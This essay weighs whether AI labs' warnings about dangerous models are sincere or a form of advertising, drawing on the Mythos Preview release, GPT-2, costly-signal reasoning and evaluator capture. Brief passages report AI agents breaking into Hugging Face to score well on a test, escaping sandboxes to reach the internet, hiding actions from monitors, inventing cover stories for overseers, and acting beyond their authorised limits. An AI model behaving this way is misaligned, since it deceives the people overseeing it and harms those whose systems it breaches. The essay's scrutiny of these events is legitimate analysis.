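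Another security company, Semgrep, got very different results when it gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files with the two showcase flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None correctly identified either flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their systems). The difference probably comes from AISLE's harness, which included prompts written for common types of flaw and several rounds of checking. AISLE therefore has a good case that people could find some of these flaws without Mythos Preview. But it didn't test whether the cheap models could build a working exploit, which is where Anthropic reported the biggest improvement.

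#### How much better was it?

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that Mythos Preview was a modest step forward. He noted that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 unknown software flaws, and that researchers had used GPT-4 to exploit known ones in 2024. On CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport called this "solid incremental progress" and suggested that the new model might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks.

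Newport was right that these skills weren't new, and many of Friedman's readers may not have known that. But a model can't improve much on a test its predecessor nearly passes, and Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym has reached that point. Newport also counted AISLE's experiment twice, as a reader pointed out in the comments. He cited it once through Fort and once through a post by the head of the AI company Hugging Face.

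Newer, harder tests showed a bigger difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Mythos Preview reached the most serious level of control on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview.

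*The AI Security Landscape*, from the labs' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that the latest models' hacking skills follow a longstanding trend. Playing down the idea of a sudden leap suited companies that didn't want new regulation, but it is hard to reconcile with a coordinated attempt to frighten people. The paper needn't contradict Epoch AI, because on a steep trend a model can be seven months early without being a complete surprise.

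It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, quoted in Willison (2026), said that one release of the browser fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of the model. Holley was admitting to flaws in Mozilla's own product, which is strong evidence that they were real. However, an older model might have found many of them if someone had spent as much money on looking. As Epoch AI warns, the same caution applies to the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations, which in May was 262% above its 2025 level, because Glasswing paid for a great deal of extra searching.

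Mythos Preview's results were much less impressive for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools and called it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". His assessment is some of the sceptics' best evidence, because he had the model's results for code he knew very well. But people had checked curl unusually thoroughly, often with other AI tools, so few flaws may have been left to find, and the Firefox and curl results can both be accurate.

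Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone can verify them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, openly took Anthropic's word. He argued that the company had demonstrated enough real flaws and recruited enough large technology firms that a false claim would quickly backfire. Some of those firms, including Google and Amazon, owned large stakes in Anthropic, so their cooperation was weaker evidence than it looked. But he was right that too many outsiders had access for an empty claim to survive long. Later tests supported him on exploits, though the sceptics' doubts about finding flaws have held up better.

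### Why did Anthropic limit access?

Anthropic helped defenders first, released a public version only after blocking the dangerous skills, and kept the unblocked version from the public, as we would expect if it restricted the model because of the danger. In its April system card, it had already said it planned to block prohibited hacking requests, and many borderline ones, in future models for general release. Marcus is right that Anthropic sold the public a model of the same class two months after calling such models too dangerous. But the June release was much less of a reversal than he suggests, because most customers still couldn't use the skills that had worried the company.

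The safeguards might not work well enough. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company released Fable 5 because it was more confident in the safeguards, and Anthropic said it had tested them extensively. An outside test would be better evidence that they work.

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone in April, when it charged partners $25 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. In June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each cost $10 and $50, or 60% less. The new model may have been cheaper to run, or Anthropic may have had more capacity, although companies also cut prices to attract customers. A shortage could therefore explain part of the delay, but it can't explain why only approved partners could use Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model and price as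 Fable 5.

Anthropic may have withheld Mythos Preview because it wasn't finished. The AI Security Institute received a better version within weeks, and Anthropic reported that earlier versions had sometimes taken reckless actions to complete a task. However, the company's staff had been using the model since 24 February, and Mozilla used an early version to find hundreds of flaws. If the safeguards were the unfinished part, this explanation is almost the same as Anthropic's own. It also doesn't explain why the company gave Mythos 5 to its partners but not to the public.

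Anthropic announced an alarming new ability, briefed officials in Washington and released a product after the news had spread. A company that wanted publicity would do all of this, but so might one that was sincerely worried, since it would also warn the public and the government and would probably still want to sell a safer version later. These events are about as likely under either explanation, so they are weak evidence for either.

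The rise in Anthropic's valuation is also weak evidence of its motive. The company may have benefited from the announcement, but its revenue was growing more than tenfold in a year and could have raised the valuation anyway. The timing is more suggestive, because Anthropic announced the model about eight weeks before it filed for its IPO and released Fable 5 eight days after filing, when it had a strong reason to impress investors. But it released several models that year, and almost any spring launch would have fallen close to the filing.

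The publicity explanation would be much stronger if outsiders had found the model ordinary, or if Anthropic had dropped the restrictions once the attention faded. The restrictions on Fable 5 also annoyed customers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions went to the weaker model. A company that cared only about sales would have blocked less. But Mowshowitz also reports measures to stop rivals from using the model for advanced AI research, which protected Anthropic's business as well as serving any safety interest it had in slowing such work.

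Anthropic sacrificed fairly little by withholding Mythos Preview, so the decision is weak evidence of sincerity. The DeepLearning.AI article, which found "elements of a publicity stunt" in the announcement, argues that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting as long as its model was ahead of its rivals'. The company could keep selling Opus 4.6. Waiting became riskier when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was cheaper to run and nearly as good at many hacking tasks, but Anthropic still gave up only about two months of general sales.

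#### Was the danger exaggerated?

Friedman's fear that any criminal could soon hack any major infrastructure system went well beyond the evidence. GPT-5.5 did as well on the 32-step attack as the first version of Mythos Preview, and its public release did not cause a catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview itself, which was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. The lack of a disaster after Fable 5's release is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic had blocked most of the relevant requests.

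Epoch AI takes a more moderate view. It thinks if everyone could use these skills, people would have to patch software much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. That would be enough reason to give defenders a head start, even if the danger were far smaller than some newspapers described.

Later events gave Anthropic more reason for caution. It had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour as "very low", but raised the rating to "low". Anthropic discussed the change in its August 2026 Risk Report and attributed it to uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

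Anthropic's executives could have worried about Mythos Preview and also been pleased by the attention. A model's ability to break into software both alarms banks and attracts investors, so the company did not need to make up that ability in order to profit from it.

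## Are warnings about dangerous AI a form of advertising?

Warnings about dangerous AI can work as advertising, but that probably isn't why most of them exist. The labs' interest in looking powerful may explain when they issue some warnings and which dangers they emphasise. It can't explain why people with no AI to sell give the same warnings, or why some employees have risked a lot of money to give them.

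The theory has some thoughtful defenders. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that companies with record valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could cause extinction. He writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." A frightening model also gets more press than one that is just better, and engineers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a lab that shares their concern.

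AI labs may also benefit if their warnings lead to regulation. In September 2026, after Amodei proposed that the labs slow down together, Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the US housing crash, called the idea "self-serving", according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. He argued that Chinese and open-source developers were eroding the American labs' advantage and that a slowdown would protect it.

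Serazio says that the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it, and that they may also be true. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls them "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. But its writer, Richard Seymour, doesn't doubt the sincerity of Evan Hubinger or of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evidence that the labs' staff are sincere therefore doesn't refute Serazio or Seymour.

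Burry's argument has a gap, because a slowdown would protect OpenAI and Anthropic only if it also bound Chinese and open-source developers. If only the leading American labs slowed down, their challengers would catch up sooner. Amodei's plan includes international agreements, so it might protect the leading labs if it succeeded, but a lab that mainly wanted to keep its lead would be taking a big risk by proposing it.

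The labs' record on regulation is mixed. OpenAI and Google opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on AI developers. This shows that they don't welcome every rule, but the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened them and not their smaller rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* points out that a safety bill proposed by Anthropic would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. A critic can fairly suspect a company of asking for rules it would find easy to follow.

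### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

People were already accusing AI labs of using danger as publicity in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and it ended the post by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Three of the seven people who wrote the post, including Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

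VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called OpenAI's decision to withhold the model a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF took no position on the decision, but warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up.

Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, set out the publicity theory more carefully than most of its supporters. OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, knew they liked stories about dangerous AI, and, as a nonprofit, could turn attention into donations. Lowe admitted that outsiders couldn't rule out the theory. He believed OpenAI partly because he had interned there and knew some of the people, but this gives readers who don't know them little reason to agree. His better argument was that researchers would eventually build something people could misuse, so they needed to decide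 how to release such work even if OpenAI had acted out of greed.

OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and other developers had released larger models. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the version half its size scored 6.72, so releasing the full model added little danger. However, other researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

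OpenAI's caution about releasing GPT-2 turned out to be mostly unnecessary, which is a reason to give later warnings of this kind a little less weight. But it is poor evidence about OpenAI's motives, because a lab that sincerely overestimated the danger would have behaved in much the same way as one that wanted headlines. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to sell and eventually released the model for free, so it lost little by waiting and earned nothing directly from the attention. The attention may still have been valuable, since Microsoft invested in OpenAI later that year.

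### Would every AI company warn us if warnings sold AI?

Many companies that sell AI have played down fears about it, though all of them would have reason to spread those fears if fear sold AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Yann LeCun mocked "doomers" while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and the French lab Mistral has mostly avoided talk of extinction. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the latest fears a distraction, though he also said that the labs should be shut down if their models prove unsafe.

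Critics can answer that these companies sell different things. Meta and Mistral built their reputations on models that anyone could download, which a frightened public might want to ban. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models they control, so fear of AI in the wrong hands makes their approach look responsible. This answer is reasonable, but critics who give it can no longer claim that fear sells AI in general.

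The narrower theory better fits the events of September 2026, when the heads of rival labs backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. A reader commenting on *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, an essay by the researcher Katja Grace, similarly argues that most of the industry's chief executives would avoid talking about the danger if doing so only hurt the industry. But the reader also suggests another explanation, that people who expect AI to change everything are more likely both to found an AI lab and to be afraid of AI. Under either explanation, we would expect more warnings from Amodei than from Zuckerberg.

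### Do warnings peak when labs need money?

In October 2024, while Anthropic was trying to raise money, Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay about how good the world could be if AI went well. The timing suggests he didn't think warning of catastrophe was the best way to attract investors.

Critics can reply that hope also attracts investors, and they have a better example from 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that in one fortnight around the start of June, both labs published warnings that AI was advancing too fast while also releasing their most powerful models yet, offering free use to attract developers and filing confidential papers to go public.

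Both examples are weak evidence because AI labs are usually raising money or preparing to, so almost anything they publish will coincide with it. A fair test would require collecting all of a lab's public statements over several years, having people who didn't know the dates rate how alarming each one was, and comparing the ratings from the months before share sales with those from other months. Nobody seems to have done this.

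The limited evidence points in both directions. Anthropic's S-1 described the danger in milder terms than its staff do elsewhere, and both Amodei and Altman sounded more reassuring about jobs just before their companies filed. But Amodei called for a slowdown two months before Anthropic's IPO, and repeated the sentiment on the day its shares began trading.

### Fear of AI is older than the labs

Grace wrote her essay because people kept telling her that AI executives had invented the risk from AI to promote their companies. She had contacted Eliezer Yudkowsky about the risk in 2008, and in 2009 she went to stay with people in California who were worried about it. She remembers about twenty of them living nearby. This was before DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2016 Grace led a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extremely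 bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

This shows that the idea of dangerous AI came before the labs, but a commenter on the essay gives the critics' reply that the labs may be using the idea to sell AI now, even though they didn't invent it. The history does make it less plausible that executives' worry must have a commercial motive. OpenAI's founders gave fear of AI as a reason for starting the company, and people who had left OpenAI over safety started Anthropic, so these executives were worried before they had anything to sell.

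### People who gain little from warning us

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that in September 2026 he called Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, stayed in academia and has become one of the best-known people giving such warnings.

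Some employees had more to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though this put shares worth millions of dollars at risk. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares back, so he did not lose them. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, according to NDTV, and two months before the company went public.

Advertising doesn't explain why these people issue warnings. Critics have two better explanations. The first is that people can benefit from warning others about AI. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against AI. These may well tempt some people, but they are unlikely to make up for a large stake in Anthropic just before its IPO.

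The science writer Philip Ball gives the other explanation in Prospect, that people in the industry have come to believe their own myth. He thinks they see AI as the product of their special genius and therefore as uniquely dangerous, and that the media defer to them because they build it. Ball may be right about some of them, but his theory is about why they are mistaken, and it needs a separate argument that they are. Seymour does offer one. He argues that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own, so it couldn't form a plan to get rid of us. That isn't very reassuring, because AI agents can do harm whether or not they really have goals. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test.

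Big Technology also argues that the warnings would be terrible marketing. Politicians responded to Coxon and Hubinger by calling for hearings and pauses in AI development, just when the labs needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations. This is a good argument against the claim that the warnings are a deliberate campaign, but it is weaker against Serazio, who thinks they help sell AI even if nobody planned them to.

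### What makes a signal costly?

Warnings are easy to make, so it makes sense to look at what the labs have given up. A costly signal is an action that would require too great a sacrifice from someone who didn't believe what it conveys. In a 2023 report on AI, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, include promises among these signals if people "will pay a price" for failing to keep them. The price can be political, financial or reputational.

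Suppose a lab can pause its training at a cost of C. The pause brings it publicity and goodwill worth B, and if the lab believes its warnings, it also expects to avoid losses of H. A lab that doesn't believe them will pause only if B is greater than C, while one that does will pause if B + H is greater than C. The pause therefore distinguishes between them only if:

B < C < B + H

Suppose a pause in training would cost a lab $500 million and bring it publicity worth $100 million. Only a lab that believes its own warnings, and expects the pause to avoid $2 billion in losses, will pause. If the publicity is worth $600 million, a lab that doesn't believe its warnings will pause too, so outsiders can't use the pause to tell the two apart. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises a related problem, "fakeability", which is how easily a lab can send a signal without doing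 what it stands for. For example, a lab could announce a pause in training that it had already planned for other reasons.

CSET's researchers cited the first version of Claude as an example of a costly signal. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch first by holding it back until another company had released a similarly capable product. Helen Toner, one of the researchers, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious interest in praising a rival.

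### What did the labs give up in 2026?

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company also stopped using them internally. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. These pauses must have been expensive for a company whose researchers now depend on AI agents, though the September pause was short and OpenAI hasn't said how much either one cost.

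The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI believed its security was inadequate, but much weaker evidence that it believes AI could kill everyone, because it may have been trying to avoid ordinary losses. Any company whose software had broken into other people's computers would fear lawsuits and regulators, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model planned for October, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) lists a public price for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 25 November, so OpenAI lost only a month or two of sales. That is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a flagship release suggests, though OpenAI did what a careful company should if it fixed the problem in the newer model.

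Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 could have cost more. He said that safety made it an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO, while Burry saw the delay as another way to make the technology sound powerful. Finances may also explain the delay. OpenAI was losing money, and that autumn it had to accept a lower valuation from private investors than it wanted, so it may not have been giving up a very attractive IPO.

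Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later told Axios that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic lost through either delay. The statement about the future isn't a costly signal, because a company that says it "may" do something loses nothing if it doesn't.

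#### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic then rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By CSET's definition, the old pledge was a costly signal only if breaking it would hurt the company. Nine months later the public still bought Anthropic's shares, so investors don't seem to have minded much.

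In Anthropic's defence, a pause by one lab may achieve little if its rivals carry on, but this was equally true when Anthropic made the pledge. Its other promises will probably last only as long as it can afford to keep them.

The same defence applies to the fortnight in June. A lab could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, just as a country may want disarmament while it keeps building weapons. Launching a new model while calling for a slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems. But an insincere lab would use the same excuse. Whether a lab supports binding rules that would cost it money, and lets outsiders check that it follows them, would be better evidence of its sincerity.

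#### What the labs' own staff told Axios

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources described debates inside the two labs. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

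An advertiser might like the claims that unreleased models are astonishing, but not the claims that executives are greedy and nobody can control the software. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price for the first time that morning. Nobody has shown that the Axios report caused the fall, but any employees who owned shares took a financial risk by talking. The sources were anonymous, though, so they risked less than Coxon did. Two dozen people also can't show how common their view is among thousands of staff.

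Customers can't refute these accounts by pointing out that the AI they use seems harmless. Parekh describes one research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in 36 hours on an unreleased model. He estimates that a customer who used the most generous $200-a-month subscription to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same time, on a weaker model.

### Sincere people can be wrong

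Even a perfect costly signal shows only that the speaker believes the warning. How much that belief should affect ours depends on how accurate the speaker's beliefs tend to be.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. Someone who works at an AI lab might have an 80% chance of believing in this risk if it were real and a 50% chance if it weren't, since people who expect AI to become very powerful are more likely to work there. The likelihood ratio is only 1.6, so learning for certain that a lab researcher sincerely believes in the risk should raise the reader's confidence from 20% to about 29%. Coxon's lost shares can't raise it further, because they are evidence of his sincerity, which this calculation already assumes.

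Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a similar distinction without the numbers. He defends Coxon against attacks on his character and thinks Coxon can tell us what lab staff are thinking, but he considers some of Coxon's claims speculative or outside his expertise. Big Technology adds that putting a figure such as 10% on the chance of extinction makes a guess look like a calculation.

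Lab staff should be much more reliable about what they have seen themselves. If there is a 95% chance they would say their models are hard to contain when that is true, and a 10% chance they would say it when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 9.5, and hearing the claim should raise a reader's confidence in it from 20% to about 70%.

People can also check this kind of warning without trusting the staff. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found more weaknesses in a separate review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed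 all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

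## Do independent evaluators and sceptics have interests of their own?

Independent evaluators of AI labs' claims have interests of their own, and so do sceptics. Some evaluators also do projects for the labs they test, and most need a lab's permission to study a model before its release. Some of the best-known sceptics sell newsletters or are building rival technology.

### Who pays the evaluators?

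METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and adds in *Why donate?* that it can't take donations from employees of the leading labs. It relies on a wide range of donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But it uses a significant number of free tokens, so its costs would rise if it lost them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, says in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it also has to compete with the labs for staff.

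Epoch AI depends far more on one foundation than on any lab. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Of these, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, roughly 96% of the total for donations with a stated amount. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which was led by Jaan Tallinn, another of Epoch's donors. These ties don't show that anyone has influenced Epoch's results, but a reader who checked only which labs pay Epoch would miss them.

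Epoch also lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, so it gains when investors become more optimistic about AI. It says it cares deeply about being free to publish what it believes, whoever funded the research. After it was criticised for keeping OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret, it promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them, according to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?*. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*, a page for potential clients, now openly describes FrontierMath as "commissioned by OpenAI".

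Artificial Analysis is a business, but its founders told the podcast Latent Space that better results are something "you can't pay us for". Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis* says the firm uses a "mystery shopper" policy to stop labs from manipulating its tests. A mystery shopper poses as an ordinary customer, so a lab can't give the tester a better model than everyone else gets. The firm joined AI Grant, a programme for start-ups run by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both went to work for Meta in 2025.

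François Chollet and Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize, also founded Ndea, a company trying to reach AGI by a different route from the leading labs. They might gain if the labs' models did badly on ARC's puzzles, which makes the ARC Prize's confirmation of Astra's 99.9% score more convincing.

The British government pays for the AI Security Institute, so the institute doesn't need the labs' money. But no British law requires labs to let the institute test their models before release. The government has also signed partnership agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

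### How a lab can influence its testers

Evaluator capture happens when a tester that depends on a lab for money or access softens its findings. This can happen without a bribe or a lie. A tester might give the lab the benefit of the doubt over an ambiguous result, because an annoyed lab could refuse to share its next model.

METR's early work shows how much control a lab can gain over evaluators by granting them access. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. In 2025 it published a report on GPT-5 and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text first, so readers could take this into account. METR said no other report on its website had required such approval.

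*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems across the industry. Labs have reportedly limited what evaluators could see and given them very little time. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September 2026, but disputes soon began over what those evaluators could publish.

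Friendship and shared beliefs can also make a tester less critical, and a rule against taking lab money doesn't prevent that. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who found that many evaluators and lab employees move in the same social circles and think alike about AI's risks. Barnes used to work at OpenAI.

Evaluators have still published findings unfavourable to labs. Epoch published o3's disappointing score on FrontierMath, and METR criticised the staff survey behind one of Anthropic's conclusions. These cases show that capture is far from complete, but not how often it happens, because outsiders don't see the findings that a tester softened or dropped.

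#### The comparison with credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the investments they were selling. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so each agency had a reason to be generous. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors who relied on the ratings lost heavily when house prices fell. Kalkar and colleagues fear that labs will shop around for evaluators in the same way.

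The comparison fits private tests of unreleased models best, since the public can't repeat them and the lab can choose another tester next time. It fits public benchmarks less well. Investors took years to discover that the ratings were wrong, but other testers can quickly expose a generous score for a model on sale.

### Why labs end up shaping the tests

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses economic theory to explain why independent tests are scarce and why labs want to influence the ones that exist. As models improve, they answer all the easy questions on a benchmark, so only the hardest questions still distinguish one model from another. Writing new hard questions requires rare experts and becomes more expensive as models get better.

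Everyone benefits from a good benchmark, but its maker receives only part of the benefit. Suppose spending another $1 million on better questions would be worth $3 million to customers, investors and regulators, and the maker could collect a fifth of this in fees. It would earn only $600,000, so it won't spend the money. Esposito and Zhang conclude that private organisations will invest too little in good tests. A lab may then be one of the few willing to pay, because it has its own use for the questions.

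They also model a lab that tries to influence what a benchmark measures:

new weight of a question = original weight + λ × effort × a

Here λ measures how easily outsiders can influence the benchmark's design, and a indicates whether the question favours the lab. The lab gains from a higher score but pays for its efforts to influence the design. Suppose its model gets 90% of coding questions right and 60% of writing questions. If each subject counts for half the benchmark, the model scores 75%. If the lab persuades the designers to make coding 60% of the benchmark, the model scores 78%, although it is no better. If each extra point brings in $10 million of sales, the lab gains as long as the persuasion costs less than $30 million.

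Esposito and Zhang conclude that labs have more reason to influence benchmarks when more money depends on the scores and when the designers are easier to influence. This is sensible, but their equations don't fully establish it. In their model the weights affect how precise a score is, and they assume, but don't derive, that changing the weights also raises the favoured lab's score. They also show only that labs have an incentive, not that any lab has acted on it.

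They propose keeping a benchmark's questions secret while publishing who governs it and how its makers choose the questions and check for contamination. They also want governments to fund tests and pay top experts more. Their evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts to evaluate and train AI and would benefit from this advice. Readers can check the algebra themselves, but they have to trust micro1 for the wage data.

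### Can companies pay for tests without choosing the tester?

Kalkar and colleagues propose a way for AI companies to pay for evaluations without controlling them. The law would make the companies pay into a shared fund. A separate administrator would choose an evaluator for each job and pay it as it completed each stage. The company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications. Payment wouldn't depend on the findings, so evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

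Parts of this plan have precedents. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992, and American public companies fund the board that oversees their auditors. But a regulator that depends on an industry's fees for most of its budget may worry about upsetting the industry as a whole, even though no single company can punish it.

Under the plan, evaluators would also write down in advance what they wanted to test and what information they needed, and a neutral body would settle disputes over access. If a company still withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by hiding things. Each evaluation would produce a public statement of the result and its limits, but only the company and official bodies would see the full report, so the public would still have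 to trust someone, though not someone the company had chosen.

American states have adopted parts of this approach. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers, but doesn't require AI companies to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have yearly audits of catastrophic risks by auditors who are financially independent of them. Most of the institutions in the proposal don't exist yet, and few people are qualified to staff them.

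All four researchers behind the proposal belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and they want evaluators to examine everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks. If lawmakers agreed, organisations like theirs would have much more work. That is a reason to seek a second opinion on how much testing society needs, but it doesn't affect whether a company should be able to choose its own evaluator.

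### Do sceptics profit from doubt?

A critic who accepts the profit-motive argument has to apply it to sceptics as well. Ed Zitron sells a premium version of his newsletter, and Gary Marcus has paying subscribers. Someone who pays to read that AI is overrated may cancel if the writer starts to praise it, which gives the writer a reason to emphasise bad news about AI. This incentive doesn't seem to determine everything Marcus says, since he praised GPT-6 Astra on its release.

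Scientists can also have a stake in a rival theory. Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs explicit rules and symbols as well as learning from data, and he would gain standing if he were proved right. Yann LeCun has more money at stake. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves, so he needs investors to believe that large language models are not enough. But he had already been saying this for years at Meta, while the company was spending billions on language models, so his new company can't be the reason he first held the view.

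Rivals' studies deserve the same treatment. AISLE's tests of small models and the Cohere researchers' criticism of Chatbot Arena both contained useful evidence, and critics found weaknesses in both by examining their methods.

#### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which questioned how well "reasoning" models, the kind that work through a problem before answering, can reason. Marcus wrote about it under the headline "A knockout blow for LLMs?" Others pointed out that Apple was well behind its rivals in AI and had a reason to belittle their products.

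The researchers gave the models puzzles and gradually made them harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain level of difficulty their accuracy fell to zero. They also began to put in less effort as they approached that level. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

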